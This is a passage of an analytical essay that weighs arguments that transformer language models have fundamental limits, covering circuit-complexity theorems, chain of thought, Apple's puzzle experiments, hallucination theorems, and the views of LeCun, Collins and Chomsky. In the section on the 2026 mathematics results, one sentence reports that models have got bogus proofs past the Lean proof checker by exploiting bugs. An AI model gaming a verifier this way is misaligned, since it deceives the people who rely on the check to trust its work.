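Merrill and Sabharwal's other examples, such as planning and solving linear equations, depend on similar conjectures. Unconditional results are rare. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how mastery of one school topic depends on mastery of others, and leaves open whether that task lies outside TC⁰.

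The limit also matters little for a series of ordinary length. One can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand shuffles take ten rounds and a million take twenty, so a network with 96 layers may have more than enough. Merrill and Sabharwal warned more generally that their negative results apply only to large enough inputs.

Later authors sometimes drop such conditions. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) states that transformers are "provably unable to compute parity regardless of scale". Parity is the old perceptron problem of telling whether a count is odd. The statement rests on a theorem by Michael Hahn about hard attention, in which a position uses only the highest-scoring positions. The theorem covers ordinary attention only under extra assumptions. Threshold circuits compute parity easily, by checking for each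 odd number whether the count equals it. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that computes parity perfectly.

### Writing out the working

Merrill and Sabharwal also noted that letting a model use its previous output "would violate our formal setup". Their result therefore does not cover chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate text and reads it back before it answers. In the cup problem, the model can write down the ball's position after every shuffle. Each pass only has to look up the last position and apply one shuffle, and a series of *n* shuffles gets *n* passes. Maxwell Nye and colleagues had tried such a "scratchpad" in 2021, and Jason Wei and colleagues made the method popular in January 2022, six months before the theorem appeared.

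Merrill and Sabharwal themselves worked out how much this adds, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

| Length of the chain for an input of *n* tokens | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | At most those in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most those that need memory proportional to log *n* |
| About *n* | At most those that take time of roughly *n*², with memory proportional to *n* |
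| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly those in P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It includes solving linear equations and most of what everyday software does. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a more concrete result, in which a chain of *T* tokens can reproduce any circuit with *T* gates. In an experiment in the paper on combining shuffles of five objects, accuracy without a chain of thought mostly stayed at about 20 per cent, the same as guessing. Writing out the partial results raised accuracy sharply, especially for shallow networks.

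These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also don't account for the computation required, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* calls very long chains "likely intractable in practice".

The TC⁰ result is a barrier result about one pass, and it still holds. The conclusion that transformers cannot solve the cup problem also requires assuming that they must answer in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal did not claim this, but they did speculate, beyond their theorem, that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and that this might be an inherent weakness of scaling. Chain of thought weakens that argument because a model can still process solutions that are already written out in parallel during training, and works serially only when it generates an answer.

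### Inputs of unlimited length

A theorem from September 2026 set a limit on chain of thought as well. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, point out that many earlier proofs build a different transformer for each maximum input length. They asked whether one fixed transformer with a chain of thought could match a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, on inputs of any length. A common design with limited numerical precision cannot, even for arithmetic, partly because rounding eventually makes the codes for different positions repeat.

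Unlimited precision helps less than one might expect. Qiao and colleagues proved that changing one token before the last in a text of *n* tokens changes the output of an *L*-layer transformer by at most

*C* (ln *n*)^(*L*−1) / *n*

where *C* is a constant for that transformer. For long enough inputs this approaches zero, so the model cannot confidently give different answers to two sums that differ in one digit. They suggest that this matters in practice for very long inputs. But with 96 layers the bound does not start to shrink until *n* passes e⁹⁵, or about 10⁴¹ tokens, so it doesn't explain any failure that a user could see.

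The same paper contains a way around this limit. An agent here is a loop in which transformers decide what to do next, call simple tools and store results in external memory. Such an agent can match any Turing machine. A laptop also has a fixed amount of memory, so it is Turing complete only if someone keeps adding storage.

### Apple's puzzles

What trained models actually do is a matter for experiment, and one of the most widely discussed experiments came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which companies train to write long chains of thought, on four puzzles of adjustable size:

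- Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves *n* discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping, in which *n* red and *n* blue counters on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping, in at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing, in which *n* actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is there too.
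- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models on puzzles of increasing size, taking 25 samples per model at each size and checking every move with a simulator. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 were allowed up to 64,000 tokens. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero beyond a certain size. The collapse began at seven or eight discs in Tower of Hanoi, which take at least 127 or 255 moves, but at only 24 moves in Checker Jumping and 11 in River Crossing. Near that point the models began to write less, with plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt made no real difference.

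Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by the AI model Claude Opus. At about 10 tokens a move, 12 discs take 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000, which is over the limit. Models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, yet the models scored zero for failing to find one. When Lawsen asked for a short program to solve 15 discs instead of a list of all 32,767 moves, several models got it right nearly every time, though he ran only a few trials.

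Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version that dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 discs. But the collapse came well below those sizes, as Lawsen's own figures confirm for Tower of Hanoi. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, so the models erred long before they ran out of room for output. The collapse also persisted when DeepSeek-R1 was made to always choose its most probable token, which removed the effect of random choice.

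They have the stronger argument about output length, but Lawsen has the stronger one about the unsolvable puzzles. His program test supports a narrower conclusion, that a model can state a procedure and still fail to carry it out move by move. A fixed risk of error per move doesn't fully explain that failure. At one error in every 40 moves, a model would solve the 31-move puzzle with five discs less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. The same model went wrong before move 50 with 12 discs, but got past move 100 with 10.

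Shojaee and colleagues wrote that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", which hints at a closure premise without asserting it. According to the blog post *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, many readers went further and took the paper to show that reasoning models don't actually reason. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison read it more modestly, as a thorough example of the trick questions that expose failings in language models.

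In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They used an inexpensive OpenAI model and no puzzle-solving program. Each call to the model received the current position and the rule for choosing a move, and returned one move. The team chose every move by a vote among several calls. Apple's experiment had shown that a model given the rule still fails in one long answer, and this one showed that the same kind of model can succeed if someone splits the work into single moves.

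### The Deterministic Horizon

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured how accuracy falls with length on a similar task, using 12 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.5. In their main puzzle, the model must give a series of swaps between neighbours that puts a row of 8, 12 or 16 items in a required order. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Their "deterministic horizon" is the depth at which unaided accuracy falls to 50 per cent, and it was between 19 and 31 for all the models.

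For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, their fitted curve for a depth of *d* is

accuracy ≈ e^(−0.02*d* − 0.0005*d*²)

This corresponds to an error rate that starts at about 2 per cent a step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. The resulting accuracy is 78 per cent at a depth of 10, 50 per cent at 22 and 35 per cent at 30, close to the measured values. On the same curve, accuracy falls below 95 per cent after two or three steps.

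On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the models scored 17 to 42 per cent with chain of thought alone and 76 to 94 per cent with access to a solver. The solver finds exact solutions to this type of puzzle, so the models only had to pass the puzzle to it and copy out the answer. Their remaining errors came from formatting and copying. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect tool gives an upper limit on the benefit. On a set of software tasks, GPT-4o's score rose from 24 to 86 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5's from 30 to 91.

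| Change from ordinary chain of thought | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Encouraging longer answers | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Telling the model the right number of steps | 3.6 to 6.9 |
| Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 perfect solutions | 0.9 |
| Giving access to the solver | More than 50 |

Guo and colleagues interpret the small gain from training as support for a ceiling set by the architecture, but one small model is weak evidence for that. Their theorem about the capacity of attention doesn't establish that ceiling either. For GPT-4o, using guessed dimensions, it allows about 18,000 bits, while an arrangement of 16 items takes only 44. They acknowledge that total capacity is not the constraint and propose instead that attention spreads more thinly as the chain grows. But the increase in spread they measured would account for only about a ninth of the rise in errors.

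The horizon also varies between models. It was 19 or 20 for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 28 for those with about 70 billion. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest horizon, 31, while the larger o3 reached 29. Guo and colleagues attribute this to reasoning strategies that extend the horizon "beyond what architecture alone predicts". They ran the reasoning models at medium effort, so those models' figures are lower bounds.

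These results point to a limit on one way of using the models, at a depth that depends on the model. The theorems about chain of thought rule out a more fundamental explanation of the kind TC⁰ provides, because a transformer with suitable weights could track the swaps without error. The trained models lack reliability. To finish 1,000 steps half the time, a model needs an error rate of about 0.07 per cent a step, or a way to catch its errors as it goes.

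Guo, one of the paper's authors, claimed more than the paper supports, as readers also did. The conference paper describes its results as evidence, lists its limitations and recommends tools. The slides for the same paper by Guo and colleagues state more flatly that past about 20 exact steps "attention can no longer track state". In a doctoral thesis with the same main title, Guo (2026) announces a proof of a ceiling set by architecture alone, and writes that past it "no amount of training moves it". That is a closure premise covering all future training, and the result for o3-mini already fits poorly with it.

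### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which people call hallucination. Several theorems appear to prove that nobody can eliminate it. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, offers one that makes its assumptions unusually clear:

1. The parts of a model hold different pieces of knowledge and compete to shape the answer, like bidders in an auction.
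2. The question makes them contest a fact that they all hold.
3. A fixed rule determines how much credit or charge each part receives.
4. An ideal answer reports the parts' knowledge truthfully, adds no confidence that they did not supply, draws on every relevant part, and is the best answer that the available knowledge allows.

Karpowicz proves that no way of combining the parts can then give an answer with all four properties in the last assumption. He also proves versions of this result for parts that report probabilities and for a simplified transformer, each with its own rule for credit.

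A small calculation shows what the version with probabilities measures. Suppose that two parts of a model give the word that actually comes next chances of 90 and 50 per cent, and the model averages them to 70. Under the usual penalty, minus the logarithm of the chance, the parts' penalties are 0.11 and 0.69, an average of 0.40, but the penalty for the combined forecast is lower, at 0.36. Karpowicz counts a gap of this sort as unearned confidence. The gap disappears if the parts agree. The output in this example is not false, since the word was the right one. Karpowicz states that the theorem does not prove the output wrong or show that "every model or every query must fail".

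Karpowicz's own example shows how little this has to do with fabrication. Someone asks how talks between two countries ended, and the model has information about the subject of the talks, which was trade, but not about their outcome. It could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz counts this reply as truthful and as using the available knowledge, but as less satisfying than an invented outcome. The reply is therefore imperfect by his standard, though most people who wanted to avoid hallucination would call it the right answer.

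A program that replies "I don't know" to everything is useless, but it never hallucinates, which proves that elimination is possible. Any theorem to the contrary must therefore assume that the system has to answer, or must count declining to answer as a failure. Karpowicz does the latter. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that a calibrated model, one whose stated probabilities match how often things are true, must hallucinate at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that it saw exactly once in training. If that share is 5 per cent, the hallucination rate is at least about 5 per cent. Their result applies to a model that generates such facts from memory, not to a system that looks them up or declines to give them.

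Checking answers against sources also changes the problem. Karpowicz proves that, under certain conditions, a program can determine whether an answer stays within what a given body of evidence implies. A system that released only answers that passed this check would never make up claims of its own, but it would still repeat any error in its sources and have to withhold true statements that they don't support. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the use, and it may suit a hospital better than a novelist.

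So the theorem does not rule out reliable systems, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. The title suggests something broader, and anyone who reads only the title will assume the closure premise that a model must answer from what it already contains.

### What counts as the same architecture

To rule out a goal, each of these limits needs a closure premise about how people may use the model.

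| Limit | Route it covers | Closure premise needed | Who went further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal's TC⁰ theorem | One pass | The model cannot reuse its output | The authors, in a labelled speculation |
| Qiao and colleagues' theorem | One fixed transformer with a chain of thought | Nothing may store or process text outside it | Nobody here, as the authors prove the way round |
| Apple's collapse | One long written solution | Nobody may divide the work or use a program | The authors tentatively, many readers firmly |
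| Deterministic horizon | One unaided chain | No training or other method helps | Guo, in the thesis |
| Karpowicz's theorem | Combining contested knowledge inside the model | The model cannot decline or consult sources | The title |

Critics sometimes object that a model with tools is no longer the system they were talking about. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools from their experiment. They compare a model that runs a program to a student who uses software in an integration exam, where the teacher already has the answers and wants to know what the student understands. The restriction is fair if the goal is to carry out a long procedure unaided, but not if the goal is simply to get the discs onto the other peg.

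For cloned mammals, the useful test was whether the author's reason still applied after the change. Adding layers to a transformer leaves the TC⁰ argument intact, so a deeper network is the same route at another setting. Adding a chain of thought removes the fixed number of serial steps on which the argument depends, so it is a new route, even though the weights are unchanged. An external memory is a new route with respect to the horizon, because the model no longer has to carry the state in its own text. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) similarly distinguishes more reasoning or search, which mostly helps a model reach what its existing evidence and tools already allow, from new evidence or the ability to run programs, which changes what it can reach.

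"The current architecture" can mean the bare transformer network or a system built on it, such as an agent. The prediction that systems built on transformers could never track a long series of swaps has been proved wrong, but the same prediction about the bare network in one pass has not. Both predictions are reasonable, but critics and enthusiasts have to choose between them before seeing the result.

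A tool can also do so much of the work that a model's success with it is weak evidence of the model's ability. Guo and colleagues supplied a solver for the exact puzzle in the swap experiment, so almost any program that could copy text correctly would have scored well. Lawsen's test was better because the models had to write their own solver, but Tower of Hanoi is such a common exercise that they had probably seen the program in training. A stronger test would use a problem with no published solution and let the model decide what to compute and how to check it.

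## Arguments that learning from text cannot reach human abilities

The theorems about transformers hold no matter what the network has learned. Other sceptics accept that such a network can compute a great deal, but argue that it learns from the wrong material or in the wrong way. The computer scientist Yann LeCun doubts that language models will ever be able to handle the physical world. The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that they can do science at its frontier, and the linguist Noam Chomsky doubts that they tell us anything about human language. In 2026 AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but none of the three had based his argument mainly on mathematics.

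### LeCun's four-year-old

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, was chief AI scientist at Meta, and now chairs AMI Labs, which has raised over a billion dollars to build an alternative to language models. In the slides for an April lecture, LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, compares what a language model reads with what a child sees:

- A large model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of text. At 3 bytes each, that is 90 terabytes (trillion bytes). Someone reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through it.
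- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves have some 2 million fibres, each carrying about 1 byte a second, and 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million comes to 115 terabytes.

In a later interview, LeCun put the text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens and rounded both totals to about 100 terabytes. He concluded that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, according to the Chinese news report *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (IT之家, 2026).

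His full argument has more to it than the arithmetic:

1. Text captures only a thin, abstract part of what people know about the physical world.
2. Predicting the next token works for text, but the same approach fails for video and sensor readings, because most of their detail is unpredictable.
3. A system that acts well must be able to predict what its actions will do.
4. So language models will not reach human-level intelligence, however large they get.

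The byte counts add little to the argument. If the two totals are about equal, the difference must lie in the kind of data rather than the amount. Byte counts also measure a channel's capacity rather than the information it conveys, and successive glances at a room are much alike. LeCun's video model, V-JEPA 2, trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, and it is also far less competent than a four-year-old.

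The second premise matters more. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, so a certain pixel will be either white (1) or black (0). A network trained to minimise the squared error does best by predicting 0.5, which is grey. Over a whole picture this produces a blur, as LeCun and two colleagues showed in 2016. Newer video generators avoid the blur by generating a single possible future. LeCun objects that they still devote resources to details that don't matter, many of them invented.

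His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each view of the world into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates the next list from the current one and a proposed action. The system only has to predict the list, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details such as the fluttering of leaves. But the encoder could also make prediction trivial by producing the same list for every view, so training has to force it to keep information. To plan, the system tries sequences of actions in the predictor and chooses one whose predicted result is close to the goal.

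LeCun accepts that AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He explains that coding and mathematics consist of fairly predictable sequences (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). As evidence of what AI still can't do, he says that no robot can clear a table and fill a dishwasher, which any ten-year-old can do without training. Teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, but nobody has a level-five car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could.

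The gap is real, but it is weaker evidence against language models than he suggests. Those 20 hours of practice come after 17 years of seeing and moving. No JEPA system has done any of these things either, so the evidence counts against every approach tried so far. Driverless taxis carry passengers in parts of several cities, which is well short of level five but hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is helpless in the physical world.

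LeCun writes in his slides that there is "no question that machines will eventually surpass humans", although at the same lecture he said that in five years people might at best be convinced they were on a good path, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He is arguing against one route to recommend another, so his argument needs only a narrow closure premise, that nobody can extend language models to do what he wants.

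### From "text alone" to "language models"

His conclusion in the interview was about training on text alone, but today's leading models don't train that way, and many also learn from images and video. LeCun knows this. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, reports him saying that language models capture the knowledge in text, images and video well, but lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect. So the first premise may be true, but it no longer describes the systems in dispute, and the argument has to rest on the second and third.

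Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training strengthens whatever led to success, weakens the third argument. A model that learns programming this way runs its code and is trained on which tests pass or fail, so it learns from the consequences of its actions. LeCun replies that such training needs enormous numbers of examples or massive simulation, and he advises researchers to use it only for corrections when a plan goes wrong. This is a serious objection for robots, which can't break huge numbers of objects while learning to handle them. But needing that much training doesn't make human abilities unreachable.

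He also claims in the slides that agents built on language models have "no way to imagine the effect of actions". That is too strong, because a model can generate a written prediction of an action's effects before the agent takes it. It is unclear how accurate those predictions are in an unfamiliar kitchen, and this is probably the most important question.

The two approaches are starting to merge. *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a talk in which an AMI Labs researcher proposed combining world models with vision-language-action models, which are robot controllers often built on language models. He cited research with a 70 per cent success rate on robot tasks. If a robot using such a hybrid eventually manages to clear a table, both camps will claim the success as support for their view.

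A useful test would therefore have to specify the system in advance. For example, it could require a network trained only to predict tokens, including tokens that represent video and a robot's movements, to clear up in a kitchen it has never seen. If the network did so regularly without practice, the second premise would be false. If it failed badly and a JEPA system trained on the same data with the same computing power succeeded, that would be excellent evidence for LeCun's argument. If both failed, we would learn very little.

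### Errors that compound

In 2023 LeCun was using a different argument, which would apply to text as well. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course for good. Then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is one in a thousand, this is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005 per cent for 10,000. He thought that fixing this would require a major redesign.

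The weak point is "for good". Reasoning models often notice a mistake in their working and go back. Suppose that a model that has gone off course has a probability *r* of returning at each token. In the long run departures and returns balance, so if *p* is the chance of being on course, *pe* = (1 − *p*)*r*, and

*p* = *r* / (*e* + *r*)

If *e* is 0.1 per cent and *r* is 1 per cent, *p* is 91 per cent and stays there however long the text gets. If *r* is zero, the formula reduces to LeCun's.

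So the argument depends on whether the system catches its errors, which varies with the task. The models often didn't catch theirs in Apple's puzzles, and the team that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs had to add a vote on every move. LeCun's slides from April 2026 don't include the formula.

### Collins on science and its language

Collins published his argument in September 2026, days after the news about Navier–Stokes. It is the broadest of the three, because it is about where intelligence is to be found. As Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, puts it, people look for human intelligence in the brain when it is really in groups. Nobody spoke English before there were English speakers, and no single speaker controls where the language goes. His case runs roughly as follows:

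1. Computers can make discoveries in a closed space, where people have already agreed on the data, the entities and the rules. Chess, Go, mathematics and protein folding are like this.
2. Much of science is not. Scientists must first settle what to look for, what counts as data and what counts as a result.
3. They settle such things as a community, and in doing so they invent new language.
4. A language model imitates members of that community by analysing what they have already written, but it isn't one of them.
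5. So it cannot do this kind of science.

One of Collins's examples is BACON, a program from the 1980s that its admirers credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. He points out that BACON received data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work out which observations to trust.

The second premise seems right, and Collins knows the subject firsthand. He spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, who argued in the 1970s over whether Joseph Weber's metal bars had detected anything. Calculation could not settle the dispute because the physicists disagreed about what a working detector should register.

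The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion is less secure, because it requires that a machine can never take enough part in a community to affect what its members say. Collins is more cautious. When he asks whether we can build machines that fully mimic human intelligence, he answers "Not yet". The magazine's introduction to the essay turns this into a claim that AI "can never make a genuine scientific discovery".

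The matrix multiplication result from October 2026 fits awkwardly with Collins's argument. The crucial step appeared in a manuscript written by AI. A human mathematician then named it the untwisting lemma, and within weeks others were building on it. Collins would expect the new word to come from people, but the idea it named had already come from the AI. He could answer that mathematics is a closed space, which is fair as long as "closed" doesn't come to mean any field in which a computer has succeeded.

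To guard against this, Collins or a critic could list the current disputes in fields where specialists disagree about what counts as a measurement. If an AI system then proposed a new concept or test, and the specialists adopted it because it settled their argument, his conclusion would be in doubt. Collins could not defend it by saying that the community had to accept the idea first, because a human newcomer's ideas need acceptance too. If AI systems repeatedly failed in these fields but did well wherever specialists agree on the data, that would support him.

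### Impossible languages

Chomsky has argued for decades that children learn language quickly because they are born with a universal grammar, which restricts the languages they can learn. No known language, for example, forms a negative by putting a word in the third position after the verb, and linguists call languages with such rules impossible. In a 2023 New York Times essay, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility", and so differ deeply from people.

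Researchers usually test this by altering ordinary text according to an unnatural rule, training one model on the original and another on the altered version, and comparing the two models' perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is the same as if there were 20 equally likely choices.

A model that struggles with randomly shuffled text has not shown a human-like grammatical preference, because shuffling itself makes text harder to predict. Ten words have 3.6 million possible orders, so a random shuffle can add up to 22 bits of information that no learner could predict. Reversing every sentence, by contrast, changes neither the number of sentences nor how likely each one is, so a perfect learner would find reversed English exactly as predictable as English.

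The first large experiment seemed to go against Chomsky. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on English and on various altered versions of it. The model learned real English fastest. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, also found that GPT-2 did much worse on reversed sentences, although they trained only one model for each condition. An older type of network showed hardly any difference.

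Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, read the 2024 results differently. The two hardest languages were the random shuffle and one that used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, which amounts to learning many languages at once. GPT-2 learned several of the others almost as easily as English. Tim Hunter found a further problem in a test that compared an ending attached directly to the verb with an ending placed a fixed number of words later. The second rule involves counting, but it also separates the ending from its verb, as many natural rules do, so the experiment could not show whether the counting or the separation caused the difficulty.

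The clearest evidence on Chomsky's side comes from Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, who extended the method to nine languages and six alterations. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily than the altered one in 28 of 54 comparisons, where chance would give 27 on average. When sentences were fully reversed, it learned the real language more easily in only two of nine cases. Ziv and colleagues note that their training settings differed from those of the 2024 study, which might explain the conflicting results. If so, the method is fragile, which is a problem for both sides.

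In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger models. The table shows how much higher, in percent, perplexity was on the altered text than on the matching ordinary text.

| Alteration | GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb marker moved four words later | 33 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Second part of the sentence reversed | 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
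| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58 | 37 | 22 | 17 |
| Random shuffle | 84 | 92 | 34 | 39 |

The gaps shrink for every alteration that follows a rule but not for the random shuffle, as the argument about information predicts. Jia and colleagues attribute the shrinking gaps to the models' size. But the Llama and Qwen models had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they were trained on the altered text, so they were more like English speakers learning a code than children learning a language. The Qwen models are a fairer comparison because they had all been trained on the same amount of text, and among them the gap for the fixed shuffle fell only from 22 to 17 per cent.

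Models and people may share a bias toward nearby information. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) built artificial languages by interleaving several simple sequences, so that up to eight neighbouring symbols gave no clue to the next. GPT-2 learned these more slowly than ordinary sequences, but eventually learned them all almost perfectly. The artificial languages had only six symbols, so the result may not apply to real languages.

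Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, asked instead whether trained models' probabilities single out bad grammar. They found that a model assigns a lower probability to "a glass of cold laptops" than to "a glass of water cold". The probabilities reflect both grammar and meaning, so they can't show by themselves what a model has learned about either.

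The claim of "equal facility" is false if taken literally, since some rule-governed impossible languages are harder for some models to learn. The weaker claim, that the models' preferences don't match people's, has held up well. Bowers and Mitchell argue that the weaker claim is enough for Chomsky's argument. Every learner must do badly on something, they say, but learning even one impossible language easily counts against a model as a theory of human learning.

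A learner can master more kinds of language than a child and still master the child's, so this does not show that language models can't reach human abilities. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) also rejects an older argument, that a system trained on strings of words can represent only strings. It replies that people learn language from sound, yet nobody concludes that people can represent only patterns of sound. Experiments have found, inside the models, the kind of nested sentence structure that linguists describe.

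To settle the narrower dispute, researchers would need to train models of several sizes from scratch, on about as many words as a child hears, and repeat each run. The altered languages should separate related words as far as the natural ones do, and differ from them only in whether the rule depends on counting words or on sentence structure. Even then, the evidence about humans would be indirect, because researchers cannot raise a child on an impossible language.

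### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow always have smooth solutions. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Both were Millennium Prize problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve.

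These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's formula for compounding errors. A long proof fails if one essential step is wrong, yet systems that write text token by token now produce long, correct proofs. The results don't affect his argument about the physical world, since he had already exempted mathematics, as had Collins. According to another Korean report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), LeCun said in October that outside mathematics and software, AI still replays knowledge that people have accumulated.

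Chomsky's claim about impossible languages is also unaffected, but there is evidence against a second claim in his 2023 essay. The essay said the programs' deepest flaw was their inability to say "what is not the case and what could not be the case". AI proved November's lower bound on matrix multiplication, which is a statement about what could not be the case.

It is unclear how far this success will spread. In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, the programmer Jay Kruer calls problems like this the "absolute best case scenario" for AI agents. Mathematicians had spent decades refining the problem's statement, translating it for the proof checker Lean was straightforward, and Lean is very hard to fool, though models have got bogus proofs past it by exploiting bugs. Most work has neither a statement that precise nor a checker that reliable. Writing an exact specification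 can take more work than doing the job, and Kruer mentions that a typical processor project has about three times as many people specifying and testing as designing.

Suppose each of a system's attempts at a proof has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success. After 50,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.3 per cent, and a proof checker will find it. Without the checker, somebody would have to pick out about five good proofs from nearly 50,000 bad ones. A system can therefore be very good at mathematics and still be unreliable at tasks where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

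Kruer is right about this, and it limits what the proofs can show about robots, laboratories or offices. But he goes further and attributes the difficulty to "structural reasons seemingly endemic to current architectures". The lack of an automatic check is a feature of the task, and it makes the work harder for people too. One could test his view by measuring whether the human effort needed to review each piece of work on such tasks falls as models improve. If it stays the same over several generations of models, he has a strong case.

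### Three lessons from the aeroplane

Sceptics and their critics both often argue from the history of flight. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that improving winged aircraft will never get us to the Moon. The physics is sound. At a height of 100 kilometres the air is about two million times thinner than at sea level, so by the lift equation the Wright Flyer would have to fly some 1,500 times as fast to stay up, or about 20 kilometres a second. A satellite needs no wings to orbit at that height, and its speed is less than 8 kilometres a second.

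Brooks's comparison allows that the goal is reachable, since people did get to the Moon by rocket. It warns that steady progress along one route may not be evidence that the route leads to the goal. The argument is incomplete for language models until someone identifies what they need in the way that aircraft need air. LeCun proposes predictability, saying that the models do well where the next item is fairly predictable and fail where it isn't. His claim can be tested, unlike the analogy alone. The analogy also leaves out combinations of methods. Since 1990, aircraft have carried small rockets to altitude and released them to put satellites into orbit, and a language model might similarly do part of a job and pass the rest to something else.

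Chomsky showed in the 1950s that simple statistical models of word sequences could not capture grammar, and some linguists still cite this against today's models. Futrell and Mahowald compare this to citing the Wrights' first flights to prove that jets can't cross the Atlantic. The comparison is fair against that argument, because later networks don't have the limit Chomsky found, but it gives no reason to think they have no other limits.

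In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the strategy and management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that AI predicts from past data, while people can hold a belief that the data don't yet support and then look for evidence. They think a language model trained on what scientists had written by 1900 would have predicted that human flight was impossible. The Wrights started from a theory, Wilbur's division of the problem into three parts, and when the published figures for lift proved unreliable, they built a wind tunnel and measured lift themselves.

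This describes the Wrights well, but the written record in 1900 was less one-sided than the argument requires. It included Lilienthal's glides and Chanute's surveys as well as LeConte's fifty-pound limit, and Wilbur Wright began by writing to the Smithsonian for things to read. A model's conclusions also don't have to match those of most of its sources. Many specialists had expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2, and AI trained on their papers proved them wrong.

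A bare language model cannot run experiments, as the Wrights did in their wind tunnel. Felin and Holweg's limit applies to a system that can only consult existing text. Their wider conclusion depends on the premise that no system built on a language model could propose an experiment, run it and revise its conclusions. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind shares some of their doubts but, according to IT之家, suggests letting AI build physical intuition by running simulations in virtual environments.

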